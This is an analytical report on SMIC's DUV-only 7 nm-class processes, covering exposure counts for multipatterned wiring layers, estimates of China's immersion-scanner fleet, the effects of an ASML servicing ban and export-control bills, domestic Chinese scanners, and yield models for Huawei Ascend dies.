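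### How many exposures a layer needs

TechInsights' mask count for N+3 is not public, but the pitches allow a rough estimate for the four finest wiring layers.

The finest pitch SMIC seems to print in one exposure is about 76 nm, so cuts much closer together than that need different masks. At a wire pitch of 40 nm, cuts in neighbouring wires need separate masks, but cuts two wires apart are 80 nm from each other and can share one, so two cut masks are enough. At 32.5 nm, cuts two wires apart are only 65 nm from each other, so the layer needs three cut masks. The mandrels need one more exposure, which brings the total to three for a doubled layer and four for a quadrupled one. This is consistent with heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, which reports apparently up to four exposures per layer.

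| Wiring layer | N+2 | N+3 | N+4 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 40 nm, 3 exposures | 32.5 nm, 4 | about 32.5 nm, 4 |
| M1 | 42 nm, 3 | 38 nm, 3 | 36 nm, 4 |
| M2 | 42 nm, 3 | 40 nm, 3 | 35 nm, 4 |
| M3 | 44 nm, 3 | 44 nm, 3 | 44 nm (assumed), 3 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 15 |

An EUV scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.33 could print each of these layers in one exposure. At a pitch of 32.5 nm, k₁ would be 0.40, which is comfortable. The same wiring would therefore take four exposures instead of 13 on N+3 or 15 on N+4.

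The estimate could be too high or too low. SMIC may need more cut masks, because small isolated openings are harder to print than long lines. But if it made neighbouring wires from materials that etch differently, a cut could overlap the next wire without damaging it, and SMIC would need fewer masks. The table also leaves out contacts and vias, the vertical connections between layers, which have similar spacing limits and need several exposures of their own.

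If SMIC gave N+4 only one M1 wire per gate, the total would fall to 14. TSMC and Intel have gone back to this ratio on their newer processes. N+5 would relax M2 as well, although M0 would still need quadrupling.

A much larger uncertainty is how SMIC does quadruple patterning on a layer. The lithography analyst Fred Chen has compared two Chinese patents for doing this. Huawei's uses double SALELE and needs eight masks per layer, while the patent from SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, uses double SADP and needs four. Both counts are consistent with doubling the basic methods, since SALELE normally takes four masks and SADP takes at least two.

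If SMIC used the eight-mask method wherever it needs quadrupling, the wiring total would rise from 13 to 17 exposures on N+3 and from 15 to 27 on N+4. The choice of method would then matter far more than the step from N+3 to N+4. Huawei's eight-mask method would give designers more control over each wire, but SiCarrier's four-mask method would use much less scanner time. A patent doesn't prove that a factory uses the method. The alternating wire widths in M0 don't show which method SMIC uses either, because four separately etched groups of wires could also differ in width. The four-mask method is the more natural assumption because scanner capacity is scarce in China.

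### Steps, weeks and money

Each exposure requires its own cycle from deposition to stripping, which has about six main steps. Four exposures therefore take about 24 steps, and the two rounds of spacers in SAQP add about six more. A single EUV exposure takes about six steps, and the difference grows when cleaning and measurement are included.

The best-known comparison for a whole process comes from ASML presentations in the mid-2010s. ASML counted 34 exposures for the critical layers of a 7 nm process that used only immersion scanners, against nine with EUV. It also counted about 60 overlay measurements without EUV and 12 with it. The comparison may overstate EUV's advantage, because ASML was trying to sell EUV machines that no factory yet used for production. It also describes a generic 7 nm process, so SMIC's count may differ.

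The usual rule of thumb, which also predates EUV production, is that a factory needs 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer. At that rate, ASML's difference of 25 exposures would add 25 to 38 days to the time a wafer spends in the factory. Moving the wiring from N+3 to N+4 would add only two or three days with the four-mask method, or 10 to 15 days with the eight-mask method.

Longer processing delays the first wafers and slows learning, and both effects matter for 2029. If a wafer takes 20 weeks instead of 15, engineers can test 2.6 rounds of changes a year instead of 3.5. Once production is steady, longer processing doesn't by itself reduce a factory's monthly output, as long as the factory has enough machines.

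In a 2016 conference paper on SAQP, Angélique Raley and colleagues set the cost of one immersion exposure at 1 and estimated 2.5 for LELE, 2 for SADP, 3 for SAQP and 4 for one EUV exposure. If these figures exclude cut masks, and each cut mask adds 1, a doubled layer with two cuts costs 4, the same as EUV, and a quadrupled layer with three cuts costs 6. The four wiring layers would then cost 18 on N+3 and 22 on N+4, compared with 16 using EUV. EUV machines have become much faster since 2016, so the extra cost of avoiding EUV is probably larger now.

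N+3 needed quadrupling in only one wiring layer, so by this measure patterning the four layers cost about an eighth more than it would have with EUV. On N+4, the difference grows to more than a third.

Finished-wafer prices suggest a larger gap. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm products. This figure predates N+3's arrival in phones and measures price rather than cost. SMIC also makes far fewer advanced wafers than TSMC and has customers who cannot go elsewhere, so patterning probably explains only part of the premium. heise online describes N+3 as expensive and probably possible only with subsidies.

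### How far DUV can go

Many observers think SMIC is close to the limit of what is economical. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that experts think China can approach 5 nm-class chips with DUV, but that bigger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times make further advances unlikely to be worth the cost. TechInsights is more pessimistic about accelerators in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). It accepts that N+3 works for phone processors but expects yields on much larger AI chips to be too low for the process to be viable. TechInsights published this in March 2026, when N+3 had been on the market for only a few months, and new processes usually improve. Its objection also depends more on die size and defect density than on what the scanners can print.

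Ahmad and Wagner see a route beyond N+3 that does not need EUV, and their sketches of N+4 and N+5 are the most detailed public version of it. But they consider N+3 already close to the practical limits of DUV in several layers, and think reaching N+5's density would cost much more than it would with EUV. Beyond N+5, they expect ordinary shrinking to become increasingly unattractive.

The two camps disagree mainly about how much China is willing to pay, and less about physics. A commercial foundry stops moving to new processes when the next one costs more per transistor than the last. SMIC can probably continue past that point because Chinese customers cannot buy from TSMC instead and the government subsidises production. Scanner time and yield would then limit its output more than money does.

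In September 2026, reports of a new Chinese transistor seemed to support the more optimistic view. The Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (IMECAS) had made gate-all-around transistors with DUV lithography. In this design, current flows through a stack of thin silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. In SMIC's present transistors, the gate covers only three sides of an upright fin, so it controls leakage less well. Samsung introduced gate-all-around transistors with its 3 nm process and TSMC with its 2 nm process, which is why many headlines called the Chinese result a 3 nm chip.

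In *Čína má tranzistory, které by konkurovaly 3nm a 2nm procesu*, Olšan concludes from the reports that the IMECAS researchers had apparently made only individual transistor structures, not a chip or even a test circuit. They measured on/off ratios of 760,000 and 970,000, meaning the transistors carried that many times more current when switched on than when switched off. Those are good values and show that the transistors work, but they don't show how closely the transistors can be packed together, and Olšan notes that the dimensions were unknown.

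The "3 nm" label comes from a theoretical argument. According to 凤凰网's *DUV光刻机也能造3nm芯片！中科院GAA晶体管重大突破* (2026), the gate-all-around (GAA) transistor design keeps its performance with wider spacing between transistors, which would make it easier to print with DUV and could in theory match a 3 nm process. Dexter (2026), in *Китай разработал GAA-транзисторы для производства передовых чипов с помощью DUV*, writes that the developers stress that they do not have a full 3 nm process. Later work on the design might allow shorter cells.

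The layers above the transistors are the harder problem. Jin (2026), in *Китай приблизился к созданию 3-нм микросхем на старых DUV-литографах*, points out that the new transistor design leaves the contacts and the M0 wiring unsolved. On N+4, M1 and M2 are the layers that need quadruple patterning, and a better transistor would not change their pitch. A better transistor could still save power, which would help accelerators even at the same density. But a factory would have to make billions of these transistors on each chip with hardly any defects, and Shilov (2026), in *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, considers a Chinese 3 nm process years away. SMIC needed more than two years to go from N+2 to N+3 without changing the type of transistor, so the working transistors are no reason to raise the density assumed for 2029 or 2030.

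Huawei seems to expect more from stacking than from finer lines. Ahmad and Wagner apply the density formula used for SMIC's processes to Huawei's roadmap and get 215 MTr/mm² of package area by 2030. If that chip has two full layers of logic, each needs only about 108 MTr/mm², slightly less than N+3 already provides. If the layers overlap only in part, SMIC would need a somewhat denser process. The roadmap rises to 295 MTr/mm² in 2031, which they think would require a third layer, some use of EUV or a much more aggressive DUV process.

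The benefit of N+4 for accelerators can be weighed against the scanner time it needs. This estimate uses ASML's figure of 34 exposures as the baseline for N+2 and changes only the four wiring layers. With the four-mask method, N+3 needs 35 exposures and N+4 needs 37, so SMIC would get 22 per cent more transistors per wafer for about 6 per cent more exposures. With the eight-mask method, the count rises by 26 per cent, from 39 to 49, and the number of transistors printed per scanner-hour falls slightly. Extra exposures for the vias and lower yields would make N+4 less worthwhile with either method. A projection that assumes the full density gain from N+4 should therefore also assume at least 6 per cent more scanner time per wafer, and should test a case in which the extra exposures cancel the gain.

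## Counting scanners and converting them into wafers

Extra exposures reduce China's chip output only if its factories have too few scanners to make them. The monthly output of one scanner is:

Wafers per month = wafers exposed per hour × hours × uptime ÷ immersion exposures per finished wafer

A month has about 730 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives a speed of 275 to 330 wafers per hour for ASML's NXT:1980Fi series, the type that China has bought most in recent years. Manufacturers quote such speeds for favourable conditions, and layers with tight overlay need extra alignment measurements, so 250 is a more cautious assumption. An uptime of 75 per cent is also an assumption. It has to cover maintenance, test wafers, repeated exposures and time spent waiting for the next batch. With the 35 exposures estimated for N+3, the result is:

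250 × 730 × 0.75 ÷ 35 = about 3,900 wafers per month

The American Enterprise Institute puts the theoretical ceiling at 2.4 million passes per scanner a year, which is 275 an hour without stopping. The example above uses 1.64 million, about a third less.

The number of exposures is harder to check. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a 7 nm chip made without EUV has about a dozen critical layers that each need two to four exposures. That makes 24 to 48 exposures, with 35 near the middle. But the middle wiring layers, which take a single exposure, probably need immersion scanners too, so the true total could be nearer 50. The last row of the table uses 50 exposures, a slower scanner and lower uptime.

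| Case | Immersion exposures | Wafers per scanner per month |
|---|---|---|
| N+3, four-mask quadrupling | 35 | 3,900 |
| N+4, four-mask quadrupling | 37 | 3,700 |
| N+3, eight-mask quadrupling | 39 | 3,500 |
| N+4, eight-mask quadrupling | 49 | 2,800 |
| Slow case: 200 wafers per hour, 60% uptime | 50 | 1,750 |

These are large numbers compared with what accelerators need. At the placeholder yields used earlier for the Ascend 950, a million H100e a year takes just under 5,800 wafer starts per month, which would occupy one and a half scanners. N+4 with the eight-mask method would raise that to about two scanners, and the slow case would raise it to between three and four. A real factory would need spare scanners, because one breakdown could otherwise stop a whole line. Even so, the extra exposures alone can't limit China's accelerator output unless its scanner fleet is very small or mostly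 used for other work.

### How many immersion scanners China has

No public register lists the immersion scanners in China, but ASML's shipments give a fair estimate of their number because the company sells almost 99 per cent of the world's supply.

ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute attributes 70 per cent of them, or about 90 machines, to Chinese buyers. The Taipei Times (2025) gives the same share, citing a US congressional investigation, and 26 per cent for 2022. ASML shipped about 80 that year, so China received about 21.

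The evidence for the 2023 share is less direct. The House Select Committee on China's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that China took a majority of ASML's dry scanners (the older type, without water) in both 2023 and 2024, but mentions a majority of immersion scanners only for 2024. China therefore probably received less than half of the roughly 125 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2023. A share between 26 and 50 per cent would mean 33 to 62 machines, and a total of 144 to 173 for the three years.

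That agrees with the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which counts about 180 imported DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. The figure must cover only immersion scanners, because China bought more than 200 dry and immersion machines combined in 2024 alone.

For later years, only China's share of ASML's total system sales is available. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts it at 41 per cent in 2024, 33 per cent in 2025 and 20 per cent in 2026. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and is expected to ship 130 in 2026. If China's share of these scanners fell in proportion to its share of total sales, China received about 74 in 2025 and will receive about 44 in 2026.

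China has probably imported about 300 immersion scanners since 2021, in line with the American Enterprise Institute's "several hundred". The estimate of 300 leaves out machines delivered before 2021, but it may include some that SMIC cannot use because they are in foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

Two larger published numbers are misleading. ASML's China chief told TMTPost (2023) that the company had almost 1,400 machines installed in the country, but that total includes every type of lithography machine. The other number, 600 DUV machines, was ASML's planned annual capacity for the whole world. A mistranslation led to a report that ASML would install that many in China by 2025, according to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).

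### Which scanners are good enough, and what else they print

Most of the fleet can probably print 7 nm-class layers. For this, SMIC does not need the NXT:2000i or its successors, which the Dutch government restricted first. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis, 2025) call the older NXT:1980 "perfectly capable" of 7 nm-class logic. They think it could go beyond 7 nm if someone subsidised the low throughput and yield. ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di in 2015, and the American Enterprise Institute believes that most of the machines China bought in 2024 belong to the same series.

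An NXT:1980 has looser overlay than the newer models, and part of the penalty is lost scanner time. Each machine has two wafer stages. Overlay is best when a wafer returns to the same stage of the same machine for every exposure, and the Dutch export thresholds refer to this case. If the wafer moves to another machine, the two machines' errors no longer cancel. SMIC can send wafers back to the same stage, which means more waiting, or use any free scanner and lose more dies. It can limit these losses by keeping its best scanners for the tightest cuts and printing the middle wiring layers on older ones.

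Memory makers compete for the same machines. Ball (2025) testified to Congress that both Huawei's chips and Chinese HBM depend on ASML's immersion scanners. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 490,000 in 2030. If each memory wafer needs 15 immersion exposures, which is only an assumption, CXMT would use about 28 scanners in 2026 and 54 in 2030.

Flash memory and 28 nm-class logic use more of the scanners, but probably not all the rest. At 10 exposures per wafer, 250 scanners could print 3.4 million wafers a month, far more than China makes on processes that need immersion. Either real scanners achieve much less than the formula assumes, or many are idle.

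Some of China's imported scanners appear to be idle. Ball told Congress that Chinese firms stockpile imported scanners or divert them to more advanced lines, and Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Combs reports in *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls* that the investment bank Jefferies found Beijing had taken an inventory of imported tools and moved some to the companies best placed to use them. If the government can move scanners between firms, the whole national fleet matters for a projection, and SMIC's own purchases matter less.

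### Capacity estimates and targets

Estimates of China's actual capacity for advanced wafers differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative. Jefferies expected nearly 50,000 for 2025.

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives a much lower starting point. Its sources put current output at under 20,000 wafers and the target at 100,000 within one to two years. One source mentioned a plan to add another 500,000 by 2030. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarised the article in February 2026, so the first target falls in 2027 or early 2028. Neither article gives a period for these wafer counts, but the industry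 normally reports wafers per month.

| Estimate or target | Coverage | Wafers per month | Scanners at 3,900 each | Scanners at 1,750 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia, early 2026 | China, output | under 20,000 | 5 | 11 |
| Patel and colleagues, end of 2025 | SMIC, capacity | 45,000 | 12 | 26 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | SMIC, capacity | 60,000 | 15 | 34 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2027 | SMIC, capacity | 80,000 | 20 | 46 |
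| Nikkei Asia, target for 2027–28 | China | 100,000 | 26 | 57 |
| Nikkei Asia, target for 2030 | China | 600,000 | 153 | 342 |

The disagreement is larger than it looks because Nikkei Asia's lower number covers all of China, while the higher one covers only SMIC. The most likely explanation is that Nikkei Asia's sources counted wafers the factories produced, while Patel and colleagues counted what the installed equipment could process. If both numbers are right, SMIC was using less than 45 per cent of its advanced capacity. That is plausible for new lines, which take months to fill, and one of Nikkei Asia's sources said the main bottleneck was the quality and quantity of output.

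Analysts may also define "advanced" differently. A line that can run N+2 can also make less demanding chips, so an analyst has to decide whether to count it. Analysts can't rely on SMIC's own classification, because the company avoids calling any of its factories advanced.

A much-quoted US estimate is consistent with all these numbers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, said that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If each chip had two dies of 665 mm², like the 910C, a wafer would hold about 80 of them. At a die yield of 50 per cent and a package yield of 80 per cent, 200,000 chips would take only about 1,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues note that SMIC gave Ascend dies a small share of its capacity because small phone chips made better business sense. Kessler's figure is therefore weak evidence of how many wafers SMIC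 could start if it changed its priorities.

The simplest projection for 2029 and 2030 extends the growth that Patel and colleagues expect, about a third a year. SMIC would then reach about 142,000 wspm by the end of 2029 and 190,000 by the end of 2030. This capacity would require 36 scanners in 2029 and 49 in 2030 at the standard rate, or 81 and 108 in the slow case. The existing fleet could supply them, but a line also needs etching, deposition and inspection tools, some of which are also under export controls. A cautious forecaster could leave capacity at 80,000 wspm.

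The target of 600,000 is much harder to meet. It would take half the imported fleet at the standard rate and more than all of it in the slow case, while memory makers are also expanding. It would also require a sixfold increase in about three years, and an executive at a foreign supplier to SMIC told Nikkei Asia that expanding very quickly remains difficult under the equipment restrictions. The target is therefore better evidence of Beijing's ambitions than of China's future capacity.

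### SMIC's process in other factories

Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, helped to copy the Shanghai process to the company's plants in Beijing. But SMIC no longer has to provide all the growth. Hua Hong has joined the effort to make advanced chips under pressure from central and local governments, with some technical support from Huawei. PengXinWei, which runs pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao, which dates from late 2023, are also preparing to make advanced chips in southern China, and both are linked to Huawei. In 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei's own factories could outproduce SMIC by 2026.

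It is less clear whether SMIC has licensed N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong's group. Nikkei Asia describes a joint effort and Huawei's help, but no licence. A licence would give Hua Hong SMIC's recipes, masks and test structures, so it could start near SMIC's current yield. Otherwise, it would have to repeat much of the learning and might get few good dies from its additional wafers in the first few years. For 2029, it is safer to assume that Hua Hong's advanced wafers yield less than SMIC's.

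The spread also makes machines easier to obtain. The House Select Committee on China found that the controls on immersion scanners apply to particular Chinese companies, while exports to the rest of the country are allowed. Factories with different owners can therefore buy more scanners together than SMIC could alone. But Nikkei Asia's national targets already include capacity at Hua Hong and Huawei, so adding that capacity to those targets would count it twice.

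### What happens if ASML stops servicing

The calculation so far assumes that the scanners keep running, which depends on ASML. They need specialised maintenance about every six months, and the American Enterprise Institute reports that ASML engineers often do it on site. As lasers and optical parts wear out and stages drift, a scanner loses accuracy before it stops working. A neglected scanner might therefore be too inaccurate for N+3's finest cuts but still able to print 28 nm chips.

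The Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that a ban on servicing would matter more than a ban on sales, because it would affect every ASML machine already in China. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for a servicing ban, claims that one could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years, which is at the optimistic end of the range. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have prepared by hiring third-party engineers and buying parts on the grey market. They could also take parts from idle scanners.

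Nobody has published a measured rate of decline, so the rates in this example are assumed. Suppose that servicing of 300 scanners ends in mid-2027 and the fleet then loses a fixed share of its capacity every year. By mid-2030, the fleet would have the capacity of about 219 scanners if it lost 10 per cent a year, 103 if it lost 30 per cent, and 38 if it lost 50 per cent.

In 2030, making 190,000 advanced logic wafers and CXMT's 490,000 memory wafers a month would take about 102 scanners at the standard rate and about 192 in the slow case. With a 10 per cent annual loss, China would still have enough scanners in either case. At 30 per cent, it would have enough only at the standard rate, with almost none left for flash memory and ordinary chips. At 50 per cent, it would not have enough even for advanced logic.

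A servicing ban in 2027 would threaten output much less in 2029 than in 2030, unless overlay deteriorated very quickly. Even if half the remaining scanners were lost each year, 75 would be left after two years, about twice the number needed to make 142,000 advanced wafers a month at the standard rate.

### The rules on sales and servicing

Dutch rules still allow some scanner sales to China. The AI Futures Project reports that China can still obtain the NXT:1980Di under licence, and scanners with an overlay value above 2.40 nm fall outside the Dutch thresholds. In April 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, complained of reports that ASML would begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (*Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). In his letter, Moolenaar (2026) quotes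 ASML's description of the NXT:1965Ci as a machine for volume production below 20 nm.

The MATCH Act's ban on immersion sales would close most of these routes. According to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the bill would also place stricter limits on exports, servicing and technical support for every factory of SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC. Covering all of these companies would remove much of the advantage of spreading SMIC's process among several owners.

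Drafts of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) treat servicing differently. A March draft calls for allies to require licences for servicing these factories and to deny those licences as a matter of policy. A June amendment (US House of Representatives, 2026) keeps a presumption of denial for exports but calls only for a licence requirement for servicing, so a government could keep approving ASML's visits.

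葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was aiming to pass the defence package, with the bill attached, before the year-end recess. If the president signed it at the end of December, the allies' 150 days would run out around the end of May 2027. Washington could then claim authority over ASML's machines because they contain American technology, including light sources from Cymer in California. ChinaTalk lists fines, seized assets and the loss of American technology as possible penalties for defying Washington.

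Even if the bill passes, it may not be fully enforced. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it enforces the law, and thinks President Trump might decline to apply the toughest provisions. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). A projection made now should assign a meaningful probability to each of three outcomes: no law, a law with servicing licences, and a full stop to servicing.

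### China's own immersion scanners

If ASML had to leave, China would need its own scanners, and it has only just begun to make them. SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker, announced a 28 nm-class immersion machine, the SSA/800, in 2023, but Tom's Hardware reports that no factory has deployed it. SMEE's most advanced product in regular production is a dry scanner for 90 nm-class chips.

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up affiliated with the toolmaker SiCarrier, has made more progress. SMIC began testing the start-up's immersion scanner in September 2025 and aimed to use it on production lines from 2027. The Financial Times compared the design with ASML's NXT:1950i, which is more than fifteen years old.

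In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making DUV machines. The next day, Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, a state-owned firm that had taken over teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to send the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

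Five machines a year is low for "mass production", at about 4 per cent of ASML's 130. ASML plans to increase its immersion capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Aishengna still imports some critical parts from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back its output in 2026. Reaching 20 machines in 2027 would require those suppliers to improve quickly and Japan to keep selling the parts.

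Aishengna has not published overlay or throughput figures. Potkin's source said that the machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. In *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, a columnist for the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips doubts that an unknown company could suddenly make an immersion scanner fit for production. ASML itself needed years after its first prototypes to get rid of the defects that immersion caused. That argument is a little weaker because Aishengna, though new, inherited teams of experienced engineers.

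Forecasts of when Chinese scanners will matter differ by about a decade. The AI Futures Project expects machines capable of 7 nm to reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. One of its methods matches Yuliangsheng's prototype with ASML's technology of 2007. From that year, it took ASML eight years to produce the NXT:1980Di and TSMC 11 years to use immersion for commercial 7 nm production. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. If the prototype is closer to the NXT:1950i, as the Financial Times comparison suggests, the starting point moves to 2009 and the range becomes 2031 to 2034.

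The bank UBS expects China to manufacture immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The two forecasts differ less than they appear to, because a scanner can sell in large numbers for making 28 nm chips long before its overlay is good enough for N+3.

In that lesser role, domestic scanners could still help by 2030, by printing undemanding layers and freeing ASML machines for advanced ones. If Aishengna met its targets and then stayed at 20 machines a year, it would have delivered 65 by the end of 2029. If each ran at 125 wafers per hour with 50 per cent uptime, which are both guesses, it would do a third of the work of an ASML scanner, so the 65 would replace about 22. Those 22 extra scanners would hardly change the number of advanced wafers if ASML's engineers were still servicing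 its machines in China. But if a servicing ban led to the loss of 30 per cent of the ASML fleet each year, they would add about a fifth to the scanners left in 2030.

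## Estimating yield and usable compute per wafer

Scanners limit how many wafers SMIC can process, but the number of accelerators also depends on how many working dies each wafer produces. The 50 per cent die yield used so far was a placeholder. SMIC does not publish its yields, so a forecaster has to estimate them from a simple model, a few press reports and indirect signs.

### The yield model

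The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on a wafer at random, like the first drops of rain on a pavement. A large paving stone is more likely to be hit than a small one, and so is a large die:

Yield = exp(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres. D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre.

Epoch AI applies the model to Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, and assumes that 70 per cent of the dies work. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 per cm². At that density, the yield would be exp(−4 × 0.26), or 35 per cent, for a 400 mm² die and 12 per cent for an 800 mm² die.

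The 70 per cent yield for the Kirin is a guess, and an error in it has a larger effect on the estimate for a larger die. If the Kirin's true yield were 60 per cent, the 400 mm² die would yield about 22 per cent, and if it were 80 per cent, about 52 per cent. The two chips may also use different processes. SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2, while Epoch AI places the Ascend 950 on N+3. N+3 probably has more defects because its wiring is finer and SMIC has less experience producing chips on it.

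Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a burst of particles may ruin one die several times over and leave its neighbours clean, so more large dies survive than the simple model predicts. The usual alternative is the negative binomial model, which adds a clustering factor, α:

Yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering, and values of 2 or 3 are common. As α rises, the result approaches that of the simple model.

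The number of whole dies on a wafer follows from the wafer's diameter d and the die area S, here in millimetres and square millimetres:

Dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × S) − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 400 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, this gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies. The formula ignores the narrow saw lanes between dies and the wafer's outermost ring, which is usually unusable. Excluding a 3 mm ring would reduce the count by another six dies.

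The table sets both models to give 70 per cent for the Kirin.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Simple model | Good dies | Clustered model (α = 2) | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 41% | 58 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 26% | 21 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 | 22% | 14 |

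For the 950, the choice of model matters less than the guess about the Kirin. For the largest dies, clustering nearly doubles the yield.

### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank each chip's two compute dies from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950 to improve yield, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

In the simple model, a wafer yields 14 good 910C dies, enough for seven chips, or 50 good 950 dies, enough for 25. Each 910C provides more compute than a 950 (0.79 H100e compared with 0.505), but a wafer of 950s still provides about 12.6 H100e, compared with 5.5 for a wafer of 910Cs. With clustered defects, the totals rise to 14.6 H100e for the 950 and 8.3 for the 910C, which narrows the 950's advantage.

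Nearly all of the gain comes from yield. The 950's throughput per square millimetre of compute die is only about 6 per cent higher than the 910C's, although N+3 is about a fifth denser than N+2. Throughput rose less than density partly because Huawei used some of the area for circuits that make the chip easier to program. A forecaster who converted density directly into throughput would have overestimated the 950's throughput.

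Even smaller dies would raise yield further. If Huawei built the same 800 mm² of logic from four 200 mm² dies, a wafer would supply about 45 chips instead of 25. The real gain would be smaller, because links between dies take up area and each extra die makes assembly more likely to fail. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argues that smaller dies with advanced packaging would give Chinese AI chips reasonable yields. This is compatible with the firm's earlier doubts about N+3, which concerned much larger AI chips.

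### Reported yields

Press reports often give a yield without the die size or the definition of a good die. The best-known figure for the Ascend 910B, about 20 per cent, came from the Korean business daily Chosun Biz in 2024. Translations of the Korean text differ, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. The text could mean that four out of five processors were unusable, or that four out of five had some defect but Huawei could still sell many of them with cores disabled. Tom's Hardware considers the second reading more likely, because a true yield of 20 per cent would make production uneconomic.

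The die size is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware expected it to be slightly larger than the original Ascend 910's 456 mm², but Patel and colleagues report that the Ascend dies TSMC made fit both the 910B and the 910C, which suggests about 665 mm². A yield of 20 per cent would imply 0.24 defects per cm² at 665 mm², close to Epoch AI's figure, and 0.35 at 456 mm².

Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cite reports from September 2024 that put yield at 50 per cent for the 910B and 20 per cent for the 910C. By early 2025, according to the Financial Times, the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40 per cent, and Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent. This is the only comparison of a Chinese accelerator's yield over time.

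If both chips use the same die, its yield cannot be 50 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. The 910C figure may be the yield of finished packages. If Huawei had assembled pairs of untested dies, a die yield of 50 per cent and a packaging yield of 80 per cent would give 20 per cent overall (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). Manufacturers normally test dies before assembling them, so the match may be a coincidence, and Huawei may have set a stricter standard for the 910C. Under either explanation, the rise to 40 per cent could have come from better assembly or looser specifications rather than from fewer defects at SMIC.

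It may not even concern SMIC's dies. Tsai and Li say the 910C is made on SMIC's N+2 process, but Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs.

Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20 per cent for the largest dies that Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, has made on N+2. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* interprets this as the share of dies that meet the intended specification. The other 80 per cent would then include dies that work but miss their speed or voltage targets, and Cambricon could sell some of these as lower-grade products. The article contrasts the figure with a yield of more than 60 per cent for test runs of TSMC's 2 nm process, but the two numbers are not comparable without the die sizes.

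The evidence for newer processes is thinner. A Korean report reposted on the SemiWiki forum forecast a yield of around 30 per cent for SMIC's 5 nm process, but the forecast predated production and gave no die size. In late 2025, TrendForce still regarded N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process with the best stability and yield.

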